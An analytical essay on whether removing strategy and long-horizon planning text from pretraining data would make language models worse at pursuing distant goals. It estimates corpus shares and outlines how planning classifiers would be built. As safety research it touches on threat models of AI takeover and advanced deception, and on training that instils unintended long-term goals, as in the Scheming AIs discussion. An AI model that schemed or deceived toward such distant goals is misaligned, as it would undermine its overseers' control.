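# Filtering strategy and long-horizon planning out of pretraining text: whether it would work and what it would cost

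## Why planning text became a candidate for removal

The text used to train large language models includes a great deal of writing about plans, such as campaign memoirs, negotiation manuals, strategy textbooks and project schedules. One proposal in AI safety is to remove this writing before training, in the hope that the resulting model will be poor at pursuing goals over long periods. The question is whether this would work and what else the model would lose.

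Existing filtering experiments mostly concern medicine, biology and weapons, so any conclusion about planning has to be inferred from them and from separate studies of how models come to plan. This evidence is enough to judge which steps of the proposal are sound and which are doubtful, but not how much planning ability a filter would remove.

### How developers build a language model

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, using a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected mixture of text. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards the results.

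*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training used 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Beam, a bigger open-weight model from the company Reflection, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, then made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

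Mid-training matters more for planning than its size suggests. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is meant to teach models habits such as checking their work, backtracking and splitting a task into subgoals, which reinforcement learning later amplifies. Some developers add planning on purpose. The mid-training data for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, includes records of AI agents carrying out long tasks, and the share of agent data grows from 1.5 to 3.3 percent over the stages of mid-training. A developer who filtered planning out of the pretraining corpus and then used a mixture like this would put it back in.

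In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, after which the model receives its reward. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the amount of time, between starting it and reaching the goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, distinguishes horizon from context length, which is how much text a model can attend to at once. Software around the model can summarise earlier work during a long task, so a small context window does not by itself limit a model to short tasks.

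Developers filter a corpus by running a classifier over it and removing what it flags. Document filtering removes whole texts, while token filtering, the subject of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removes only the flagged words. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train two models from scratch, as Anthropic did, one on the filtered corpus and the other on an unfiltered corpus with the same number of examples. Such filters can work on factual knowledge. The one in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* lowered scores on a test of biological-threat knowledge to near chance without notable loss elsewhere.

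### The argument from short episodes

People want to limit AI's ability to plan because they worry about losing control of it. *The Scale Problem in AI*, an online essay, points out that many feared catastrophes probably require planning over long periods. Advanced deception, for instance, requires predicting how one's behaviour will look to people later. A model that could not plan that far ahead would be less dangerous, whatever its aims.

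Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that models could be useful without long-horizon planning. They contrasted designing a bridge, where others can judge the design on its merits, with setting a company's strategy for a decade, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has tried it. They expected most of AI's value to come from work like designing the bridge, and suggested that safety researchers put more effort into systems that are just as powerful but restricted to short horizons.

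Applied to planning ability, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning changes a model according to what happens within an episode. Whatever happens after the episode ends has no effect on the reward.
2. If every episode is short, no reward ever depends on how a long plan turned out, and the model gets no direct practice at long plans.
3. The model has no other way of learning to plan over long periods.
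4. The model will therefore be weak at it.

The point about rewards is mostly sound, but it depends on how an episode is defined. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines an "incentivized episode" as the period after an action within which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, this period cannot exceed six months, because no weight update depends on anything later. It can also differ from what developers call an episode. Suppose they call each day an episode, but a sacrifice today raises tomorrow's reward. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues on this kind of problem, in which simple policy-gradient agents ignored the next day, while a different algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to make the sacrifice. A developer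 who wants short horizons therefore has to examine the training set-up as well as the nominal episode length.

Short episodes can also give a model practice at long plans if a supervisor rewards it today for steps that look likely to raise profits next year. Carlsmith notes that this may produce a model that optimises for next year's profits, even though the rewards were given before those profits were known. The argument therefore holds only if episodes are short and the people or programs giving the rewards don't judge steps by their long-term promise.

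Developers have had practical reasons to keep training episodes short. Barak and Edelman argued that the learning signal may fade exponentially as the horizon grows. If each step has probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward *H* steps away is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With *p* at one percent, an agent reaches a reward 100 steps away about 37 percent of the time, and one 1,000 steps away about once in 23,000 attempts. Long episodes also take calendar time, and nobody can run many year-long episodes one after another.

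These obstacles have turned out to be weaker than they looked in 2022. *KLong* (2026) describes training agents for extremely long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Keeping episodes short is now a choice, and the argument applies only to a developer who makes that choice and accepts any resulting loss of competitiveness.

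### Planning ability and distant goals

Barak and Edelman wrote mainly about what AI systems would pursue. They count an agent as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. A planning filter instead targets planning competence, the measured ability to choose and carry out a sequence of actions that reaches a distant goal. A model can have this competence without having any distant goals of its own.

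In Carlsmith's example, someone asks an AI how to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good next steps but can't think of them, the AI's best way to earn that immediate reward is to suggest steps that do lead to the billion, even though the plan spans more than a year.

Training on a short-term task can also produce a long-term goal. Developers might train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes, and the model might end up wanting gold coins for all time, because both aims earn the same reward in training. Removing strategy manuals from the corpus wouldn't directly prevent this, though it might make the model worse at getting the coins.

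*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly distinguishes a model that does not think about the future from one that places no value on it. According to the post, not thinking about the future probably handicaps a model significantly, since many tasks need some anticipation. A planning filter would aim to make a model think less about the future, so the model would share some of this handicap.

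Some writers doubt that ability and goals are so separate. They argue that anything that reaches a distant target despite repeated obstacles must keep steering back toward it, and that this looks like wanting from the outside. Carlsmith suggests a weaker connection, in which long training episodes accustom a model to reasoning about remote consequences and so make distant goals somewhat more likely to form. If either view is right, a filter that damaged planning might also make a model somewhat less likely to have distant goals. Even so, a low score on a planning test would be poor evidence that a model has no such goals, so the filter has to be judged by its effect on ability.

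### What models learn about the long run from text

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to the short-episode argument in the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, saying that a model does have another way to learn. He agreed with much of the essay, including that AI's comparative advantage would tend to be in short, well-defined decisions, and he thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could considerably delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal.

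Barak asked whether the way developers train models almost directly contradicted long-term goals. Training needs an enormous number of updates, so success has to be measurable on a short, bounded exchange. Christiano agreed that this made it harder for models to learn complex skills that can be judged only over long periods. But language models already understood reasonably well how the world develops over longer periods, although they were trained only to predict the next word. Christiano expected this understanding to keep improving without a longer training horizon, and thought that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model to pursue long-range goals.

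Christiano also suggested that most long-range planning is short-range thinking applied to long-range questions. A manager can draft a five-year plan in an afternoon by reasoning through the steps, noticing a problem and revising. Christiano left open whether forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply involves a longer horizon that can't be broken down this way. Barak similarly forecast that a self-driving car would cross the United States by splitting the trip into many small drives, without anyone having trained it on a reward for arriving in Los Angeles. Barak found this fairly reassuring, since people could follow each piece. It is less reassuring for anyone hoping to keep a model from planning, because good short-range reasoning would be most of what the model needs, and short episodes train that reasoning.

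Training on next-word prediction favours looking ahead, even though the model outputs one token at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a chess game, where working out how the opponent will reply several moves later helps to predict a strong player's next move. The same should hold for a transcript of a negotiation, where the next sentence often makes sense only given what the speaker hopes to get an hour later.

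Models also train on a very large amount of text. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens a year and that future AI systems would train on a trillion or so. They equated this to five million years of a worker's intake, but their own figures give half a million. They argued from this comparison that training, rather than experience on the job, would determine a system's basic abilities. At two million tokens a year, Beam's pretraining corpus comes to about twelve million years of intake. The comparison also shows how many accounts of other people's plans a model takes in before its first episode.

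*The Scale Problem in AI* explains what such accounts add. The essay imagines an AI that learns from recordings of a fixed length. From fifteen-second recordings it could learn how objects move and collide, but probably not how people organise in politics over years. From fifteen-minute recordings it might learn to charm or alarm someone on the spot, but not to foresee who would later turn against it. Yet GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was fairly good at long-range problems. The essay attributes this to GPT-3 having learned from human descriptions, which compress events and pick out the factors that matter at the relevant scale. An AI could in this way adopt strategies from human behaviour, media and theories, which the essay calls "strategy-stealing".

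One commenter on the essay thought that even short episodes would push an AI to learn about the long run. For example, an AI with fifteen minutes to act would benefit from knowing that Bob hates his job and plans to quit within three months, because that makes him easier to bribe. The essay's author replied that this applies only to factors that the AI can observe and that vary within the episode. According to another comment, some of what an outstanding chief executive knows will never show up in short episodes, and an AI would have to learn it from people. This is the most favourable case for a filter, because human writing may be the only source for that part of planning.

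### Why filtering looks like the repair

A model can learn long-range planning from text as well as from practice. If the relevant text were removed from pretraining and mid-training, practice might again become the only way to learn it, and short episodes would then limit what the model can do, as they did before. Research on reinforcement learning makes this somewhat plausible. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that gains from reinforcement learning depend on skills the model already has, and *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) examines how the make-up of pretraining data affects planning.

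Neither Barak and Edelman nor the essay on the scale problem proposed a filter. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a course project, suggested a similar idea, which was to have an existing language model score each training text for behaviours such as deception or power-seeking, and then delete or rewrite the worst texts. The project did not train a model to test this. Its proposal also targets bad conduct, which is a narrower target than planning. For example, a schedule for building a hospital is a long-range plan with nothing deceptive in it.

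*Scheming AIs* gives a general reason for doubt. Carlsmith observes that developers can try to keep facts about the world and the training process out of the training data, but that more sophisticated models are harder to stop from inferring what is missing. Whether models can infer planning in the same way depends on what planning consists of, and Christiano's suggestion and the scale problem suggest different answers. If long-range planning is mostly short-range thinking, its ingredients are in nearly every text that reasons from one step to the next, including proofs and bug reports, and removing books on strategy would not remove them. If it depends on knowing how rivals, markets and institutions behave over years, a classifier could plausibly find much of the writing that contains this knowledge. Both may be partly true, in which case a filtered model might still divide a year-long project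 into sensible steps but misjudge how other people will respond to them.

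## What counts as planning text, and how much of a corpus it fills

A developer who wants to remove planning text first has to decide which texts count. A negotiation manual is a more obvious candidate than a bread recipe, although the recipe may set out a longer chain of dependent steps. Depending on the definition, the filter would remove between half a percent and about 60 percent of a web corpus, according to the rough estimates below.

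### Three definitions

The narrowest definition covers only explicit planning text, meaning text that is mainly about strategy, negotiation, management or military campaigns. This is what most people picture when they hear the proposal. Library classifications already include most of these subjects, so the definition is fairly easy to apply.

A broader definition counts any text written as a plan, as instructions, or as a record of people carrying out a plan, whatever its subject. This includes project schedules, how-to guides, meeting minutes, post-mortems (in which a team reviews what went wrong), and issue threads (in which programmers discuss a fault until someone fixes it).

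The broadest definition is based on function and counts any passage in which someone pursues a goal through several steps. It includes embedded planning, meaning planning in a text about something else, such as the escape in a prison novel or a newspaper's account of a takeover bid.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* formally describes planning in terms of a starting state *s*₀, a goal *g* and a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T that turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. It also defines a skill, or script, as a pair (*d*, *P*), where *d* describes a task, such as making a cup of coffee, and *P* lists the steps in order, such as finding a mug and pouring water. How-to guides have this form, so a text's form is a reasonable first clue to whether it contains a procedure. However, a bare list of steps leaves out the reason for each step and what to do if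 it fails.

The same paper separates planning knowledge from planning patterns, which are general habits that carry over between tasks, such as breaking a job into subgoals. Planning knowledge consists of procedures and solutions for particular tasks, such as knowing that landlords will often accept a lower rent in return for a longer lease. A filter by subject would mostly remove knowledge about rivals, customers and institutions. Patterns are spread much more widely, and only a filter using the definition by function would remove most of them.

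The definitions run from narrow to broad, but the broadest does not cover everything the narrower ones do. A textbook chapter that defines market share and explains how to calculate it counts by subject, even though nobody in it pursues a goal. Minutes that record only who attended a meeting contain no planning but count by form. A developer who adopted the broadest definition would have to decide whether the text it misses matters.

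### A rubric and five passages

People who label text need rules for unclear cases. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and by format. They developed their rules by having a language model label sample pages and then reading its answers. They told the model to choose the most prominent label if several fitted, and to judge topic separately from format, so an excerpt from a book about a first date goes under social life rather than literature. When the model's labels kept switching between comment sections and discussion forums, they merged the two categories.

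A rubric for planning can work the same way:

1. Subject: read the whole text. Answer yes if a one-sentence summary would have to mention strategy, negotiation, management or a military campaign. A passing mention is not enough.
2. Form: ignore the topic. Answer yes if most of the text is a plan, a set of instructions, or a record of work towards a stated end.
3. Function: read one passage at a time, up to about 200 words. Answer yes if you can name a goal, the person who has it, and at least two actions taken for its sake, the later one depending on the earlier. The person may be the reader whom the text instructs. Events that merely follow one another in time do not count.
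4. If an answer depends on how you read the rule, mark it as borderline and write down why.

The table applies these rules to five invented passages.

| Passage | Subject | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation guide: "Before you meet the landlord, decide the highest rent you would pay and where you will live if the talks fail. Open below that figure, then offer a longer lease in return for a lower rent." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
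| Recipe: "Soak the beans overnight. Next day, simmer them for an hour, and start the onions halfway through so that both are ready together." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's story: "Mina's kite was stuck on the roof and the ladder was too short. She dragged the ladder to the shed and climbed onto the shed, and from there she could reach the string." | No | No | Yes |
| Software bug thread: "The export crashes on large files. I thought it was running out of memory, but doubling the memory changed nothing, so I logged every row instead. Row 4,012 has no date. Fix attached." | No | Yes | Yes |
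| Mathematical proof: "To show that *n* is even whenever *n*² is even, it is enough to show that an odd *n* has an odd square. Write *n* = 2*k* + 1. Then *n*² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which is odd." | No | No | Borderline |

The definitions agree only on the negotiation guide. In Mina's story, the plainest case of embedded planning, she meets an obstacle, finds an intermediate position and reaches her goal from there. Nothing about the story's subject or layout would cause a filter to flag it. The bug thread, unlike the negotiation guide, shows a person giving up a wrong idea and trying another. A thread like this may be more useful than the guide for teaching a model to recover from setbacks, yet a filter by subject would leave it in, even if that ability is what worries the developer.

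The proof is borderline because its label depends on wording. The writer states a subgoal with the phrase "it is enough to show" and then reaches it through algebra. A terser writer would give the same reasoning in algebra alone, and a labeller could then reasonably say that nobody in the passage is pursuing a goal.

Labellers would probably often disagree about what counts as planning text. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) had six people label 1,150 web documents by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level, with three people labelling each half. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of people who labelled the same documents scored between 0.38 and 0.54, while two large language models scored 0.81 with each other. Deciding whether someone in a passage is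 pursuing a goal takes at least as much judgement as deciding what type of document it is. A developer could get consistent labels from a model, but somebody would still have to decide whether those labels were right.

### Why ordinary text carries planning

A reader can understand Mina's story only by seeing why someone would drag a ladder to a shed. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson built a theory of understanding around this kind of inference in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). They argued that people follow stories by working out the plans and goals behind what the characters do.

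In familiar situations, readers rely on scripts, or stereotyped sequences of events. The book's best-known example is a restaurant visit, in which customers come in, order, eat, pay and leave. If a man in a story orders a steak and later leaves a tip, readers assume he ate the steak, though this is never stated. Where no script fits, readers construct a plan. In another example, Willa is hungry and takes out the Michelin guide. To connect these two facts, a reader has to infer an unstated chain of subgoals: Willa wants to eat, a restaurant would serve her, she needs to find one, and the guide lists them.

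This is a problem for any filter, because stories leave much of their planning unstated. Deleting the words that express a plan would leave Willa's story unchanged. Schank and Abelson were writing about people, and about programs that researchers supplied with scripts and plans by hand, so their theory does not show that a network trained to predict words will learn to make the same inferences.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that it will, at least in part. Andreas starts from how text comes about. A writer has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D* about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance *U*. A training corpus contains only the utterances, so the distribution that a language model learns to approximate is

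p(*U*) = Σ p(*U* | *I*) · p(*I* | *B*, *D*) · p(*B*, *D*),

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. The model never observes these hidden causes. But each document usually comes from someone whose aims are fairly coherent, so a model that works out those aims from the first half of a document will predict the second half better.

Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles that were not labeled by author type. Partway through an article the network had not seen, a linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting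 state to the average for A-type articles, 89 percent of its output was A-type statements. The network had learned to model authors because doing so helped it predict text.

A 2021 study by Li and colleagues, which Andreas reviews, provides evidence closer to planning. They examined language models trained on text adventures and laboratory protocols, where the next sensible action depends on the current state. The models' internal representations encoded facts such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97 percent accuracy. When the researchers altered the representation so that a full beaker became empty, the models never produced an instruction to pour it out. The models had learned from the text which actions were possible in which state, which a planner needs to know.

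Andreas acknowledged that the experiments found only narrow aspects of belief and intention, useful for particular tasks, and that the models of 2022 often failed to track them. Andreas also noted that standard planning algorithms search through branching possibilities, which a network of fixed depth cannot in general do in a single pass. Inferring what a writer wants is a smaller achievement than reaching a distant goal. The argument therefore supports the claim that models learn from ordinary text how goals and actions fit together, but it leaves open whether this amounts to planning over long periods.

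Andreas observes that people write web text to achieve particular goals, such as selling a product or getting a refund. If a definition by function counted the author's purpose, nearly all human writing would be planning text. Under the rubric, a passage therefore counts only if the goal and the steps appear in it. A filter that followed the rubric would leave in a great deal of text from which a model can still learn to infer authors' goals.

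### Published shares of web text

No one has published figures for the share of a corpus that is about planning, but figures exist for topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 of each and had a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, label 100,000 web pages. They then trained two small classifiers to imitate its labels and ran them on 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in most training corpora. The labels are usable but not exact. The large model assigned a format with at least 75 percent confidence to only 79 percent of pages, and the format classifier matched its label on about 92 percent of those.

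By topic, politics makes up 7.9 percent of the tokens, finance and business 7.5 percent, and history about 2.3 percent. By format, personal blogs are the largest at 22.9 percent, followed by product pages at 11.5 percent and news articles at 9.0 percent. Tutorials, which include recipes, make up 3.6 percent, creative writing 1.9 percent, and technical documentation 0.6 percent.

Wettig and colleagues found that a page's topic and format are nearly independent. The normalised mutual information between them was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (redundant). Multiplying a topic's share of the corpus by a format's share therefore gives a fair estimate of the share of pages with both. For business tutorials, the result is 0.27 percent of the corpus. By the same estimate, only about one business page in 28 is a tutorial, so a filter for how-to guides would leave most writing about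 business in place.

*Essential-Web v1.0* offers finer labels on a much larger corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Each document has a subject code from a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System. In Dewey's scheme, general management is at 658 and military science at 355, so three-digit codes could pick out much of the narrowest target. Other labels record the type of document and whether its knowledge is factual, conceptual, procedural (concerned with methods) or metacognitive. The dataset is public, and its makers say that writing a query to select documents takes less than 15 minutes. Such queries could produce better numbers than the ones below.

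Finer labels are less reliable, however. Hojel and colleagues compared the model that supplied their training labels with two stronger models on a random sample. On the same kappa scale, agreement was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the second, 0.64 for the third, and 0.62 for the type of knowledge. The labels closest to planning are therefore among those on which even strong models agree least.

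### Estimates for the three definitions

The ranges in this table are estimates that combine the published shares with guesses about how much of each category is planning text. The paragraphs after the table give the arithmetic so that readers can substitute their own guesses.

| Definition | What the filter removes | Estimated share of web tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whole pages | 0.5 to 5% |
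| Form | Whole pages | 4 to 11% |
| Function | Only the passages that qualify | 10 to 30% |
| Function | Every page with such a passage | 35 to 60% |

If planning text is defined by subject, it has to be picked out of business, politics and history, which together fill 17.7 percent of the corpus. Most of this text has little to do with planning, since the business category alone covers insurance, credit cards, taxes and marketing. The formats most likely to explain a subject at length are tutorials, knowledge articles, academic writing and longer nonfiction, which fill 16.5 percent of the corpus. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of 2.9 percent for pages in both groups. If one in six of those pages is mainly about strategy, negotiation, management or a campaign, planning text fills about 0.5 percent of the corpus.

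The upper end of the estimate uses a ratio from medical text. Health fills 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wettig's corpus. When Hojel and colleagues selected scientific medical documents that were technically correct and showed some reasoning, they kept 433 billion of their 24 trillion tokens, or 1.8 percent. The strict selection was a little over a quarter the size of the broad topic, although the two figures come from different corpora. Applying that ratio to business, politics and history gives about 5 percent. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*, so even a narrow planning filter might remove more text than exists on the web about mathematics.

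Under the definition by form, tutorials and customer-support guides make up 4.4 percent of the corpus, which is the low estimate. Documentation and question-and-answer forums add 1.4 points. Issue threads mostly fall under comment sections, and many blog posts and list articles are instructions. Counting a quarter of comment sections, a third of list articles and a tenth of personal blogs brings the total to about 11 percent. Minutes, schedules and post-mortems have no label in Wettig's scheme, so they are scattered through other categories.

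This range is probably too low for corpora that include PDFs, because organisations often publish plans, minutes and evaluations in that format. PDFs make up only about 0.6 percent of the files in Common Crawl, and most developers have ignored them because extracting their text is hard. But Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* contains about three trillion tokens from them, an eighth as many as *Essential-Web v1.0*. Developers also add source code from elsewhere, and the issue threads that come with it would also count as planning text by form.

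The definition by function requires a different split of the formats. Product pages, site listings, spam, data tables, list articles, legal notices and similar formats rarely show someone pursuing a goal, and together they make up just under a third of the corpus. The other 69 percent consists of blogs, news, discussions, tutorials, fiction and other formats in which people do things and talk about doing them. If half to nine-tenths of that text is on pages with at least one qualifying passage, document filtering would remove roughly 35 to 60 percent of the corpus. If the qualifying passages fill a quarter to half of those pages, token filtering would remove roughly 10 to 30 percent of the corpus.

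The last step of the estimate relies on the weakest guesses, because no study has counted such passages in general web text. The estimate would fall considerably if the rubric required ten dependent steps rather than two, and a developer worried about long-horizon planning might well want a stricter threshold. But a high threshold would leave short sequences in the corpus, so choosing one assumes that a model cannot combine them into longer ones itself.

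### How selection changes the shares

Developers usually score Common Crawl pages for quality and train on only the best, which changes the proportions. Wettig and colleagues examined two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The researchers also calculated which mixture of topics and formats would give the best results on two common tests, MMLU for exam-style knowledge and HellaSwag for commonsense reasoning. The table gives percentages of tokens.

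| Category | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Mixture tuned for the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |

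The share of business writing falls in every case, while the share of instructions rises. Tutorials alone make up a fifth of the tuned mixture. For a developer who selects data this way, the low estimate for the definition by form would be closer to 20 percent than to 4, and a filter by form would remove text whose share the developer had deliberately increased. The estimate for the definition by subject would change less, because history and politics grow by roughly as much as business shrinks.

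### Planning habits in mathematical text

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted planning patterns directly, though only in mathematics. They looked for four habits: subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps), backward chaining (reasoning from the desired result to what it requires), verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (dropping an approach that has failed). They had the language model Qwen-2.5-32B count how often each habit occurred in each of 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They gave the model examples of what to look for, such as a writer who proposes to isolate *x* in one equation and then substitute it into another.

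Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even though the makers of both collections had selected text for mathematical reasoning. A likely reason is that people publish finished solutions. A mathematician who spends a week on a wrong approach usually leaves it out of the proof, and a textbook's worked example shows only the steps that lead to the answer.

This finding complicates the definition by function, which treats all goal-directed passages alike. Sequences of steps are everywhere, but explicit accounts of people noticing a mistake and changing course may be rare and concentrated in places such as bug threads, forums and laboratory notebooks. A filter aimed only at those accounts would remove much less text than the table of estimates suggests. Removing them could still affect a model more than their volume implies, since Gandhi and colleagues later found that a small amount of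 text rich in these habits changed how much a model gained from reinforcement learning.

Their count is a limited guide to whole corpora. Mathematical pages are a tiny and unusual part of the web, and habits that are rare in proofs may be common in memoirs or repair forums. The count also depended on explicit wording, so it could easily miss backtracking by a writer who tries three substitutions in a row without remarking that the first two failed.

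### Text written by models

The published shares mostly describe human writing. Wettig and colleagues drew their pages from Common Crawl snapshots that end in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, so those pages largely predate the spread of model-written text. *Essential-Web v1.0* includes pages up to September 2024, but its "Machine-Generated" label covers garbled text and filler such as "lorem ipsum", so a fluent article by a chatbot would be labelled as an article. Neither set of labels can be used to measure how much of today's web text comes from models.

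Developers also have models write such text. For their experiment, Gandhi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite mathematical web pages as a question, a train of thought and an answer. They made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, and for one they told the model to include the planning habits they were studying in the thoughts. A model also rewrote the best pages of MegaMath, a public mathematics corpus. In tests by Hojel and colleagues, a model trained on the rewritten pages scored 41.4 percent on a set of mathematics questions, compared with 32.3 percent for one trained on the best collection of unrewritten pages. Results like these give developers a reason to use more rewritten text.

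Rewriting can spell out planning that the original author left implicit. A terse proof that is borderline under the rubric becomes a first-person account of someone setting subgoals and checking results. The account is still about mathematics, so a filter by subject would pass it. A filter by function might also pass the original proof if it ran before the rewriting, which would then add the planning to the corpus.

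Transcripts of AI agents are the densest source of planning text. A typical transcript records a goal, a long series of actions and their results, and the agent's decisions about what to do next. Nearly all of it counts as planning text by function, and most of it also counts by form. If a mid-training mixture as large as Olmo 3's had the same share of agent data as ZGCM-1's, it would contain between 1.5 and 3.3 billion tokens of transcripts. That is far less planning text than a web crawl contains, but it comes later in training and shows complete attempts at long tasks, including the failures.

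Developers can leave out the transcripts and rewritten documents they produce themselves without using a classifier, because they know which files contain them. Transcripts that other people post online are harder to find, because they enter the corpus through the crawl, mixed in with everything else.

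## Building a classifier for planning

After defining planning text, a developer has to find it among trillions of tokens. Several teams have published their methods for filtering other subjects. EleutherAI looked for biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's search for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes how Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

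The three teams took broadly the same steps, nearly all of which are harder for planning. They collected labelled examples and trained a classifier that needed little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. They then chose whether to remove documents or tokens, set a threshold, and scanned the text.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of the target text that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of the text it flags that really is target text. Low recall causes leakage, meaning that the model trains on target text the filter missed, and low precision means that the developer throws away text the model should have had. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

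F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a tenth of a corpus is target text and a classifier flags everything, its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

### Collecting labels

EleutherAI started with a collection that experts had already sorted into 24,453 papers on worrying topics and 66,360 on general biology. Nearly all of it was scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a language model rewrite the papers on worrying topics as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 real web pages.

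Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions about weapons.

Rathi and Radford wanted a label for every token, which is much harder to get. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. As a model processes a token, it represents that token as a long list of numbers. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features, called latents, are active only on text about a recognisable topic. The labelling then went as follows:

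1. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a short description of each latent, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded latents with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average. They required two because some latents are so broad that they respond to plain biochemistry.
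3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical latent was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, and not only the word "catheter".

All of these methods need a clear definition of the target. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions, then listed exclusions such as psychiatry, public health and childcare. Planning has no comparable syllabus. A classifier trained with management textbooks as its positive examples would recognise the subject of management. To recognise planning by function, it would also need examples from stories, repair forums and recipes, which someone would have to find and label.

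Two existing prompts are examples of how a language model might do the labelling. Gandhi and colleagues counted four planning habits in mathematical web pages, and chose those habits partly because they are easy to spot. They recognised backtracking, for instance, by text that explicitly contradicts and replaces an earlier step. *DESIGNER* (2025), a paper on generating training questions for reasoning, includes a prompt that gives web text a point for each of the same habits, with sample phrases such as "Let's check" and "I made a mistake". Neither prompt would detect much planning in the story of Mina, who drags a ladder to a shed to reach her kite, because she never says what she is doing.

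People may not agree on the right labels either. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel et al.) lists agreement far above chance as a requirement for any labelling scheme, whether people or models apply it. Labels for what a passage does may not meet that requirement. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two people sorted 120 remarks by function, such as supplying data, correcting a fact or drawing ideas together. One used the label for drawing ideas together 36 times and the other used it 16 times. Even after excluding remarks that either person had marked "none", their Cohen's kappa was only 0.23, not far above chance. The paper attributes the low agreement to the labelling scheme and notes that an automatic labeller cannot be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

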